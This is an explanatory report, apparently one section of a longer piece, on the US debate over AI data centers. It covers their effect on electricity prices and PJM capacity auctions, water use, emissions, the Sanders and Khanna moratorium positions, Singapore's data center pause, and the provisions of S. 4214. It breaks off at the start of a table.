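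Data centers can also raise bills through the wholesale market. In much of the country, utilities buy power from independent generators through a regional grid operator. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough power, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for every plant. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants for being available during future peaks in demand.

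A little extra demand can raise prices sharply in a tight auction. Suppose an operator needs 100 MW and can get it at $50 per megawatt, for a total of $5,000. Data centers then add 5 MW, and the only plants left bid $100 per megawatt. Every plant then receives $100 per megawatt. The data centers pay $500 for their 5 MW, and the other customers pay $10,000 for the same 100 MW, up from $5,000.

In this example, the data centers pay the same price as everyone else, so nobody is subsidizing them in the usual sense, but other customers' costs have still doubled. Much of the dispute about bills comes from people treating evidence about subsidies as evidence about price increases, or the reverse. High prices should eventually attract new power plants and bring prices down, but plants take years to build, and turbine shortages and slow grid connections have made the wait longer.

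### The mid-Atlantic auctions

The clearest evidence that data centers have raised costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity market for all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company that watches PJM's markets for problems, compared the capacity auction for the year starting June 2025 with a scenario that had no data center demand. It found that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion, or 174 percent, to the auction's cost, according to McCullough (2026) in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*. The auction cost $14.7 billion in total, so it would have cost a little over $5 billion without data centers.

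The July 2026 auction, which covers the year starting June 2028, came to $16.4 billion. The monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that, or 38 percent, to data centers, BTW Media reported. Over the last four main auctions, the monitor attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46 percent. The individual years are hard to compare because a price cap PJM had agreed with Pennsylvania's governor cut $13.1 billion from the two auctions in between, according to Utility Dive.

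The auctions cost customers less than these sums suggest. PJM's *2026/2027 BRA Report* notes that some utilities supply their own power or have separate contracts, which shield them from the auction price. Capacity is also only one part of the cost of electricity. All wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent in a year, Utility Dive reported from the monitor's annual review. The $9.3 billion is about a seventh of that. If supply makes up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, as the Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told McCullough, data centers added, very roughly, 4 to 7 percent to the average bill in the region. Customers whose utilities buy at the auction price would have paid more.

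Beer and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm E3, attribute less of the price increase to data centers. They compared the same auction with the previous year's and found that growth in demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the increase. The other half came from causes such as changes in market rules and plant closures. This doesn't directly contradict the monitor's figure, because E3 measured only what had changed in one year. Its baseline included data centers that were already operating, while the monitor removed all of them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the E3 study and reviewed it before publication, yet the study still attributed about half of the increase to growing demand.

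The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, also judged the results of three of the auctions "not competitive" in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

PJM's own forecasts support the view that data centers are driving demand. It expected peak demand in the year from June 2027 to be about 5,250 MW higher than the year before, with data centers accounting for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase (PJM, 2025). The auction for that year left the region about 6,520 MW short of its reserve target, compared with 210 MW the year before. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) attributes the shortfall to the surge in data center demand and "global supply chain friction". Building new plants faster would therefore also have helped.

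But the auctions charge customers for forecast demand, and forecasts can be wrong. An article in RTO Insider argued that developers may never build most of the projects that have asked utilities for connections, and that inflated forecasts may have cost consumers billions of dollars. A moratorium could affect auction prices fairly soon, since PJM would have to lower its forecasts before the planned sites would have started drawing power. Data centers already in operation would continue to push prices up.

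A town in PJM can't avoid these costs by refusing a data center. Kiowa County Press' *AI data centers are using more power* reported that Joseph Bowring, who leads Monitoring Analytics, said a data center anywhere in the region affects prices throughout it. This regional effect is a better argument for acting above the local level than anything in the December letter.

### The rest of the country

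Outside PJM, the evidence is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no clear relationship between growing demand and rising rates across states. In one, by the consulting firm Bates White, Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases. California and New York had the largest rate increases, although their demand fell. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a similar pattern, except in PJM.

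These comparisons can't show that data centers keep rates low. Developers look for places with cheap power and room to expand, so the low rates may have attracted the data centers. A working paper from Georgia Tech provides a better test by comparing rates in counties before and after their first data center arrived. It found a small average increase. Beer and colleagues mention this result but think it needs further investigation.

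Virginia is puzzling because it is in PJM and has more data centers than anywhere else. Part of the explanation may be that its main utilities own power plants, which protects their customers from some of the auction price. Customers in neighboring Maryland are much more exposed. Between March 2021 and March 2026, average residential prices rose 74 percent in Maryland and 94 percent in the District of Columbia, compared with 42 percent nationally, according to McCullough. Virginia's data centers may have raised bills more in Maryland than in Virginia. But prices also rose 73 percent in Maine and 58 percent in New York, which are outside PJM, so a steep increase doesn't prove that data centers are responsible.

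All this makes the December letter's claim about bills hard to defend. The groups wrote that data centers had largely driven a 21.3 percent rise in rates from 2021 to 2024, "drastically outpacing inflation". Consumer prices rose by about 16 percent over those years, so rates did outpace inflation, but not drastically. Fuel costs, storm and wildfire protection, and the replacement of old equipment had large effects on rates in that period. The expensive PJM auctions didn't raise costs until June 2025, after the period the groups chose. The groups would have had a stronger case about 2025 and the years ahead.

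The industry's allies also choose convenient dates. *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, points out that electricity prices are 6 percent lower than in 2010 after inflation. It puts data centers near the bottom of the list of causes for price increases and fuel, especially natural gas, near the top. That fairly describes the past 15 years, but for most of that time demand was flat and AI data centers barely existed. A national average also hides what has happened in Maryland.

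The research firm Rhodium Group probably gives the fairest summary. Nationally, growth in electricity demand has come with lower prices because it made better use of existing equipment. But the amount of construction developers now propose could change that, and the proposals have already raised prices in PJM.

### Do other customers subsidize data centers?

The industry's strongest reply is that data centers cover the cost of serving them. E3 found no evidence, in a study for Virginia's legislative audit commission, that data centers had shifted costs to households or small businesses. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, found that the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. That surplus could reduce other customers' rates, but spread over a million customers it would be only $3.40 each.

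Beer and colleagues conclude that no quantitative evidence shows a past subsidy. They acknowledge that few studies exist and that most use historical data, which is of little use for judging the much larger sites now under construction.

Outsiders also can't easily check who pays. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, told PolitiFact that utilities and state regulators keep data center rates from public review. He argues that the costs are real and that utilities generally spread them over all ratepayers. Because the contracts are secret, the lack of evidence for a subsidy is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

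Companies have offered to pay more to resolve the dispute over power bills. AEI's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills* describes Microsoft's January 2026 pledge not to let its data centers drive up electricity rates. The White House later sought similar commitments from other companies. Khanna's alternative to a moratorium also depends on making companies cover their own costs.

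Whether this works depends on what "paying their own way" covers. A data center can pay for its own power line and substation and still push up the auction price for everyone else. Monitoring Analytics wants to require new data centers to either bring their own generation or have PJM buy power for them separately through 15-year contracts. Either rule would keep their demand out of the auction that sets other customers' prices. If regulators adopted one and it worked, it would address most of the complaint about bills without stopping construction. But new plants are slow to build, so a strict version of the rule might delay many data centers anyway.

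### Where the 267 percent figure comes from

A much more dramatic figure has become common in this debate. In June 2026, Sen. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote that people living near large data centers had seen their electricity bills rise "by as much as 267%" over five years. The fact-checking site PolitiFact traced the number to a September 2025 Bloomberg analysis and rated Warren's statement "Mostly False".

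Bloomberg had examined wholesale power prices, which utilities pay generators, at tens of thousands of nodes, the points on the grid where the operator calculates a local price. At some nodes near data centers, prices rose by as much as 267 percent between April 2020 and April 2025. That figure is the largest increase, not a typical one. The starting date also matters because in April 2020 the pandemic had closed much of the economy and power was unusually cheap.

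The description of the figure changed as people repeated it. Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) called the increases "power costs", which readers could easily take to mean bills. CBS News and Fortune described them as increases in consumer bills, and Warren's office cited both outlets when McCullough asked for evidence.

A wholesale increase of that size would raise a household's bill by much less. If supply initially made up 30 to 50 percent of the bill and the utility passed on the full 267 percent increase, the bill would rise by about 80 to 130 percent. Utilities also buy power at many nodes, often under longer contracts, so one expensive node would have an even smaller effect. Bloomberg's analysis is useful evidence that wholesale power became much more expensive in some places near data centers, but it doesn't show how much of a household's bill is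 due to them.

### Water

Data centers use water in two ways. Some evaporate it on site to cool their chips. Those that buy ordinary grid electricity also depend on power plants, many of which use water for cooling. That water may come from a different river in another state.

Food & Water Watch forecast that by 2028 AI data centers could use 720 billion gallons a year "simply to cool the facilities". This can't be right if it means evaporation on site. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. The group assumed 300 TWh of electricity, and even if every bit of that became heat that had to be removed by evaporation, it would take:

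- 300 billion kilowatt-hours ÷ 0.68 = about 440 billion liters
- 440 billion liters = about 117 billion gallons

The group's figure is six times higher. Cooling towers also drain some water to stop minerals from building up, but far too little to explain the difference. The 720 billion gallons probably include water used at power plants, and perhaps water that the plants take from a river and return.

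Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, while the power plants that served them consumed about 211 billion. At about 39,000 gallons a year per household for indoor use, the figure in Food & Water Watch's forecast, the on-site water would supply around 440,000 households and the power plants' water around 5.4 million. Most of the water use therefore depends on how utilities generate the electricity, since wind turbines and solar panels need very little water.

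The small national total for on-site use doesn't show how much a data center can affect one town. By the same arithmetic, a 100 MW data center that ran at full power and got rid of all its heat by evaporation would use over 900,000 gallons a day, as much as nearly 9,000 households use indoors. That might make little difference to a city with a large river, but it could be a serious problem for a small town with a shrinking aquifer, especially since evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot days, when other demand is also highest.

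Developers can avoid most of this water use by cooling with air instead of evaporation. Air cooling generally takes more electricity, which strains the grid further and may use more water at power plants, but it could make sense in a dry area with spare power. Because the right choice depends so much on the place, water seems a better reason for strict local permits than for a halt that applies equally in Arizona and Michigan.

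### Emissions

The IEA projected in November 2026 that carbon dioxide emissions from the world's data centers would rise 70 percent by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Their electricity use would double over the same period, so the agency assumes that each unit of electricity will produce roughly 15 percent less carbon dioxide than it does now. If the grid gets cleaner more slowly than that, emissions will rise faster.

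In April 2026, the IEA projected that data center emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes today. That increase is meaningful while governments are trying to cut emissions, but even in 2035 data centers would account for only about 2 percent of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

American data centers will probably rely more on fossil fuels than the letter's 56 percent suggests. Kitson wrote that the IEA expects natural gas alone to supply around 60 percent of their electricity by 2030. Gas now generates 40 percent of all US electricity, according to ITIF. One reason for the higher share at data centers is on-site gas power. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of it could be running data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but it found that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth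 of these projects, so many may never operate.

Supporters of AI sometimes reply that it will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption. That is more than three times the electricity that data centers are likely to use in 2030. But the saving depends on companies overcoming barriers such as poor data and a lack of skilled staff. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

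A US moratorium would reduce emissions only if companies didn't build the same data centers abroad. The IEA expects coal to supply nearly half the electricity for AI data centers in China by 2030, and renewables to supply around 70 percent of the electricity for data centers in the European Union. Building a data center in Sweden instead of Virginia might lower its carbon dioxide emissions, but building it on a coal-heavy grid would probably raise them.

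## December 2025 to February 2026: Sanders's first call, the Stanford speech and Khanna's disagreement

On 16 December 2025, eight days after the environmental groups wrote to Congress, Sanders posted a video calling for a national moratorium on building AI data centers. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, wrote that he was "likely" the first member of Congress to do so. He wanted the same halt as the groups but for different reasons, and didn't mention data centers' effect on the climate.

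Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* (2025) lists three questions Sanders raised in the video. He asked who was pushing AI so aggressively, and answered that it was the richest people on Earth. He asked what AI and robotics would mean for the working class. If they caused mass unemployment, he said, "how will people survive if they have no income?" He also asked what would become of the millions of children who were growing isolated and turning to AI for emotional support.

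Sanders said very few members of Congress were thinking seriously about unemployment on that scale, as quoted in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Halt on Construction of New Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2025).

A halt on construction would address some of these worries better than others. It might delay job losses by limiting how much work AI can do. It wouldn't change who owns the AI companies, and it could even help the richest of them, since smaller rivals would be unable to build data centers. It also wouldn't keep a lonely teenager away from a chatbot that runs on existing computers. The moratorium would help with ownership and protect children only if Congress used the extra time to pass other laws.

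### A few allies in January

A month later, only a handful of members of Congress supported Sanders's moratorium. Rep. Ilhan Omar of Minnesota thought one "would be a good idea", and Rep. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan fully endorsed one, according to Business Insider's *Bernie Sanders's AI data center pause isn't catching on in Congress yet* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez, who would later introduce the House version of his bill, hadn't made up her mind. She said data centers were pushing up energy costs and shouldn't get a "blank check from Congress".

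Other Democrats agreed with Sanders's warning but not his remedy. Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote that he didn't want a moratorium, but that Sanders was right about the country "sleepwalking past risks which alarm even the optimists". Rep. Mark Pocan of Wisconsin said Sanders was pointing out the right problems, but "this Congress isn't going to do that."

Hawley, who later changed his mind, told Business Insider that local voters should decide on data centers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected that Sanders would block data centers even where states wanted them and the sites generated their own power. A national halt would do that, but Sanders had moved well beyond the usual complaint about electricity bills. A data center with its own power plant may do little harm to ratepayers, but it can still run the AI that Sanders wanted to slow down.

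Support had widened a little by the time Sanders was preparing a bill. E&E News' *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* named Rep. Pramila Jayapal of Washington, a former chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, among the interested lawmakers. Most members of both parties still disliked the idea.

### The evening at Stanford

Two student groups, the Stanford Speakers Bureau and the Stanford Democrats, hosted Sanders and Khanna on 20 February 2026 for an event called "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?" The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026) reported a full house of over 1,000 in Memorial Auditorium. Khanna (2026), in a Fox News op-ed adapted from his remarks, gave the number as over 1,600 and called it the largest turnout there since President Barack Obama's visit in 2015.

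The event ended a several-day tour of California. In Los Angeles on 18 February, Sanders had helped launch the campaign for a ballot initiative to impose a one-time 5 percent tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. On the day of the Stanford event, he and Khanna met privately with technology executives. Gambino reported that neither would name them, though Khanna described them as "senior leaders" at the "most prominent tech companies".

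Sanders also met about 25 representatives of student organizations before going on stage. He told them that too few people were going into public service because faith in government was low. During the town hall, students asked about antitrust rules for AI companies, union membership and the cost of college. One student was from West Virginia, where developers are planning many data centers. Sanders urged the student to go home and help build a political movement there.

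Eva Jones, a graduate student in the audience, told The Stanford Daily that the proposed moratorium felt "really personal". She plans to work as a hydrologist on the Columbia River, where Google has data centers.

### The speech as an argument

Sanders's case, as reporters recorded it, went roughly as follows:

1. AI and robotics are changing society faster than any earlier technology did.
2. Congress and the public aren't prepared.
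3. A few billionaires control the technology and will take most of the gains.
4. Tens of millions of people will lose their jobs, and many will lose contact with other people as well.
5. The country should therefore slow AI down, and a halt to new data centers is the way to do it.

Sanders compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, but with much faster change. His claim about speed combines measurable trends with a forecast about society. Researchers can track how quickly AI models improve and how much companies spend on them, and both have risen very fast. But the labor market studies published so far have found no change on the scale he described.

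Congress had passed no law to protect workers displaced by AI, which supports Sanders's claim that it was unprepared. But some members were working on the problem. In November 2025, Hawley and Democratic Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI, and Khanna, who was sitting next to Sanders, had his own plan. Sanders also said the public had "not a clue" about what was coming, but in a 2025 Pew survey cited by Gambino, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. That suggests people were worried about AI even if they underestimated its speed.

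The claim about billionaires has several parts. Ownership of shares in AI companies is a matter of record. The owners' motives for investing are much harder to establish, and Sanders offered mainly his own judgment. *Bernie Sanders talks about AI* (Redmond, 2026) reports that he asked whether Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Peter Thiel were working for the benefit of humanity, and said "I know these guys" and "I don't think so." The share of future gains that will go to owners can only be forecast, and it depends on taxes, wages and competition. The belief that such concentrated wealth is wrong is a value judgment, which people could reject even if they accepted all of Sanders's forecasts.

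The job losses are also a forecast, which Sanders took from industry leaders and from projections like his own staff's. He asked how the country would pay for Medicare and Social Security if those jobs disappeared. Workers and employers together pay 12.4 percent of wages, up to a yearly limit, into Social Security, and another 2.9 percent into Medicare. If a company replaces an employee with software, the payments on that employee's wages stop, even if the company's profits go up. The worry is therefore sound if AI greatly reduces total wages, but no study has shown that it is doing so.

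Sanders's remarks on the meaning of work were mostly about values. "Are we superfluous in the process?" he asked, according to the San José Spotlight. No one could answer that with labor statistics, but the concern explains why he might want to slow AI down even if the government paid everyone who lost a job a generous income.

Sanders's case for a moratorium also assumes that Congress would use the time well. He asked for a serious public debate, but a pause doesn't guarantee one. Khanna agreed with most of what Sanders said about wealth, jobs and the speed of AI but came to a different conclusion.

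### Do people depend on chatbots for emotional support?

Sanders told the students that a restaurant in Washington had offered a Valentine's Day special for people and their "AI buddies". When they laughed, he replied that "a lot of people are becoming dependent upon AI for their emotional support". Researchers have studied this dependence for several years, so the claim is one of the easier parts of the speech to check.

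His main figure came from a poll by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology. He also used it in the Senate five days later, in a speech titled *Artificial Intelligence* in the Congressional Record, where he said that 72 percent of US teenagers had used AI for companionship and that more than half did so regularly (Sanders, 2026). The poll, of 1,060 teenagers in the spring of 2025, asked about "AI companions", programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or a character. The 72 percent had tried one at least once, many of them out of curiosity or for entertainment. "Regularly" meant at least a few times a month. About a third of the teenagers had used a companion for social interaction or relationships, and most users still spent more time with real friends. So the poll is good evidence that AI companions are common among teenagers but weak evidence that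 teenagers depend on them.

A 2025 study of adults by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, comes closer to measuring dependence. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and measured their loneliness, their contact with other people and their emotional dependence on the chatbot. The people who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and they socialized less. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

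In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of around 800 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a low number, and its method can detect only the signs it was designed to detect. Still, even this estimate supports Sanders's phrase "a lot of people", although they are a tiny share of users.

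He was careful to raise the long-term effects as a question. Four weeks is too short to answer it, and adults may respond differently from children, who were his main concern in December. The evidence is strong enough to justify research and probably some protection for minors. It is a weaker reason to stop building data centers, because a rule about how companies design chatbots for children would address the problem directly.

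### Khanna's seven principles

After the event, Khanna declined to support the moratorium. He wanted to "steer" AI, and told the audience that he was neither an "accelerationist", who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, nor a "doomer", who expects it to end in catastrophe. He called himself an "AI democratist". Khanna set out seven principles:

1. Keep humans in the loop. Self-driving trucks, for example, should still have a human driver, just as planes have pilots.
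2. Make every large company bargain with its workers, so that displaced employees move into new roles and share the gains through higher wages, profit sharing or shorter workweeks.
3. End the tax code's bias toward machines, and pay every American a yearly "data dividend" for the data they generate.
4. Create a Future Workforce Administration to employ people in public service, and open 1,000 trade schools and technology institutes.
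5. Make data centers serve the communities that power them. Companies would pay their full electricity bills, use renewable energy and dry cooling, create local technology jobs, and provide computing for schools and libraries.
6. Stop algorithms from spreading hate to keep people engaged. Platforms would lose their legal protection under Section 230, the law that shields them from liability for what users post, when they amplify violent content.
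7. Set up a strong federal agency to regulate AI, with mandatory third-party checks of advanced models.

Some of these would restrict AI more directly than a moratorium would. Khanna wanted to start with the country's 3.5 million truck drivers. If every self-driving truck had to have a driver, a company would save little on wages by buying one, however good the technology became. A halt on data centers might slow the development of self-driving trucks, but it wouldn't stop companies from replacing drivers with trucks that already work.

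The tax principle is based on a comparison by the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimates that companies pay about zero tax on digital tools, while employers and employees together pay something like 30 percent when a company hires a person. A business can also deduct the cost of a robot faster than the robot wears out. Suppose a worker and a machine each cost $50,000 before tax and do the same job. A 30 percent tax raises the worker's cost to $65,000, so the company will choose the machine even though it is no more productive. Taxing both equally would remove that incentive without banning anything.

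To pay for the jobs program, Khanna proposed a modest wealth tax and a "token tax" on AI that businesses use to displace labor. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process. They would be easy to count, since AI companies often charge by the token. It would be much harder to decide which tokens businesses had used to displace workers, because an accountant checking a spreadsheet with a chatbot and a firm using the chatbot instead of an accountant might send very similar requests.

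Much of the plan overlaps with the remedies in the October report by Sanders's staff, who also wanted shorter workweeks, more power for workers, a tax on automation, and an end to fast write-offs for equipment. Sanders and Khanna mainly disagree about whether companies should be allowed to build new AI data centers while Congress debates such laws. Khanna would allow it, but a moratorium would stop construction until lawmakers agreed on protections.

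Khanna had a reason to accept that. He thinks AI can help cure cancer, cut the cost of housing and make it easier to start a business, and he described the aim of his program as "not to slow innovation, but to ensure its benefits reach every American". A pause would delay those benefits along with the harms. But his plan needs a new federal agency, new taxes and a large jobs program, and Pocan's doubts about this Congress apply to all three. If lawmakers passed none of them, trying to steer AI would have the same effect as leaving it alone.

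### The Singapore and Finland models

Khanna pointed to Singapore and Finland as examples for data centers, where he said technology companies bear the cost of their energy use. Singapore is an odd example for an opponent of a moratorium, because it had its own moratorium on data centers.

The Singapore government told the industry in 2019 that it was temporarily pausing the growth of data centers. Data centers use a lot of land, water and energy, and the government wanted their growth to fit its climate commitments, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB). Officials used the pause to consult the industry about conditions for new sites. On 4 March 2022 a minister announced that the government intended to lift the pause, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2022) reported, and applications opened that July.

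Companies then had to compete for a limited amount of capacity. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), from the government's media and technology regulator, required a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower at full load. PUE, the main measure of efficiency, is the total energy a data center uses in a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a site with a PUE of 1.3 uses 0.3 units of energy for cooling and other overhead for every unit that goes to computing. Applicants also needed a green building certificate at the top "Platinum" level and plans to reduce carbon emissions, and they had to show what they would contribute to Singapore's economy.

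The government tightened the conditions in a second round, which it announced in EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025).

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| PUE at full load | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | A plan to cut emissions | At least 50% of the site's power |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
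| Winners | Four operators, July 2023 | Four operators, August 2026 |

Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance won the first round, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre-call* (2023). In the second, Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia provisionally received 50 MW each. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) says they will all build on Jurong Island, an industrial area where the government has set aside land for a data center park. The park could eventually reach 700 MW, according to Caillavet's *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (2025).

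The efficiency rule alone would change little in the United States. At the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, total capacity is about 1.3 times computing capacity, already close to Singapore's 2022 standard. (The comparison is approximate because PUE is based on energy use over a year, not capacity.) The rule also wouldn't limit the size of data centers. Singapore limits growth by rationing megawatts. Its two rounds awarded 280 MW in total, little more than a quarter of the computing capacity at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana.

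Singapore is a much smaller country. It has more than 70 data centers with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, according to eWeek's *Singapore’s AI Infrastructure Push*, so the second round will add roughly 14 percent to that capacity once the sites are running. That is still slow for an industry whose largest sites have been doubling in size every ten months. If Congress copied the whole Singapore model, it would pause construction for about three years and then let the government decide how much companies could build, which is closer to what Sanders wants than to what Khanna described.

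Singapore's conditions also differ from Khanna's, since the main requirements in the two rounds don't cover dry cooling, computing for schools, or who pays for new power lines. But Singapore is evidence that a government can use a pause to write rules and then lift it. One drawback is that scarce land and strict rules led global technology companies to look for alternatives such as Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

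Khanna's reference to Finland is less clear. In discussions of data centers, the country is best known for using their waste heat. Many Finnish towns have district heating, a network of pipes that carries hot water to homes, and a data center can warm that water with heat it would otherwise release into the air. This benefits residents, which fits Khanna's fifth principle. But most American towns have no such network, and there would be little demand for a Texas data center's heat in summer.

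### How Khanna's position has changed

Khanna still opposed a moratorium after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March. He told Broadband Breakfast that data centers should provide renewable energy, dry cooling and local investment (*Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI*). He was still promoting his seven points in May, when he discussed them with Fortune (2026).

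By August, Khanna had moved partway toward Sanders. On 6 August 2026 he introduced a resolution listing ten rights for communities affected by AI data centers, including rights to reject any proposed data center and to ban data centers within 2,500 feet of homes, schools and hospitals. The most important change was a right to adopt "statewide pauses on new data centers". According to *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, 2026), a pause could last until the state had protected residents from higher electricity bills, safeguarded local water supplies and given communities a real say over construction.

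Like Sanders's proposal, this would stop construction until lawmakers had passed protections. But Khanna's conditions concern bills, water and local control, not jobs or the safety of AI. A company that couldn't build in one state could build in another, so a pause in a single state would help its residents but might not slow AI.

In *Data Center Bill of Rights*, Khanna asks the House to declare that Congress "should enact" these rights. Such a declaration has no legal force, so the resolution wouldn't create any of the rights by itself. The resolution also doesn't include a national moratorium.

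Reporters have described Khanna's new position differently. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, counted Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez as the only potential Democratic presidential candidates who had supported a data center pause, "to varying degrees". Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, treated Khanna's resolution and Ocasio-Cortez's bill as competing visions. Both descriptions are fair, because Khanna now accepts pauses as a tool for states but hasn't endorsed the national halt he declined to support at Stanford.

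### Sanders takes the case to the Senate

On 23 February 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a local moratorium, Sanders said that people no longer saw his idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite". Two days later, he repeated much of the Stanford argument on the Senate floor and announced that he would soon introduce a bill "to ban the development of new AI data centers".

Since December, Sanders had added the electricity and water that data centers use to his reasons. These had been the environmental groups' main concern. He also gave more attention to the danger that people could lose control of AI. He said Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, had told him there was "a real chance" of it, and researchers he met in California had compared AI companies to people building a plane while flying it.

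Sanders gave more figures than reporters had quoted from his Stanford speech, and they vary in quality. He said the length of tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, or more than tripling each year. The figure comes from METR, a research group that measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR had already estimated a faster rate for recent models, so Sanders was if anything too cautious. However, most of the tasks involve software, and progress on them may not carry over to nursing or truck driving.

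He said four companies would spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026, and that this was ten times what the country spent each year on the Moon landing, as a share of the economy. The $670 billion is about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), while Apollo averaged roughly 0.2 percent a year. The comparison is accurate for Apollo's average but not for its peak in the mid-1960s.

Sanders's most dramatic number was wrong. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has predicted that AI will have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. Sanders multiplied the two and told the Senate that AI would have "100 times the impact". If Hassabis is right, the impact per year would be 100 times as large, but the total impact would be only ten times as large.

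Sanders also said that Jeff Bezos planned to replace at least 600,000 Amazon workers with robots. The New York Times had reported in October 2025 that Amazon's executives hoped automation would let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 additional people by 2033. That figure refers to jobs Amazon might never create rather than to current workers it plans to dismiss. The difference matters to current employees but may matter little to people looking for warehouse work in 2033.

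His example of electricity use was more reasonable. He said a data center Meta is building in Louisiana would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes. At average household use, that is a constant draw of about 1,450 MW. No site now on Epoch AI's list has that much power for computing, but the figure is plausible for one of the largest sites under construction.

Sanders answered Sacks's charge about China by saying the United States shouldn't compete with anyone to be first to eliminate millions of jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet". He wanted the moratorium to give "the global community" time to work together on the risks. He didn't explain what would happen if China kept building in the meantime.

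He also didn't specify a minimum size for the data centers a moratorium would cover, say whether companies could expand existing ones, or set conditions for lifting it.

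## March to June 2026: what the AI Data Center Moratorium Act says

Sanders introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, a month after his Senate speech, and it supplied most of the details he had left out. The bill sets a size threshold for some data centers, would stop companies from building new sites or upgrading existing ones, and lists the laws Congress would have to pass before work could resume. It had no cosponsors that day and went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

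The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings that quote warnings from AI leaders and have no legal force. Section 3 contains the moratorium, the conditions for ending it and a reporting requirement. Section 4 bans some exports of computing hardware.

The sponsors also published a summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which differs from the bill in ways that would matter to a developer. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted the summary as if it were the bill.

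### Which data centers the bill covers

To count as an AI data center under section 3, a facility has to meet three tests:

1. It stands on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites".
2. The same company, or companies under common control, own or operate it.
3. It develops or runs AI models "at scale", or it has a capacity of more than 20 megawatts (MW) and a design that includes either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack.

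The first two tests keep a company from avoiding the 20 MW threshold by dividing a campus among subsidiaries. They also apply to a landlord who rents space to many tenants, because the bill covers "multi-occupant" sites.

The bill sets no minimum size for data centers that run AI at scale, which several accounts left out. Mollenkamp's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* described the halt as covering sites that run AI at scale *and* exceed certain electricity loads, but the bill joins the two conditions with "or". Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a law firm article, mentions only data centers of 20 MW or more.

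Twenty megawatts is small for an AI site, about a fiftieth of the computing capacity at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle. The rack threshold of 20 kilowatts is also low, about twice what an ordinary rack draws and less than a fifth of what a standard Nvidia AI rack draws.

Four invented sites show how the tests work:

| Site | AI at scale? | Over 20 MW? | Dense racks or liquid cooling? | Does the moratorium apply? |
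|---|---|---|---|---|
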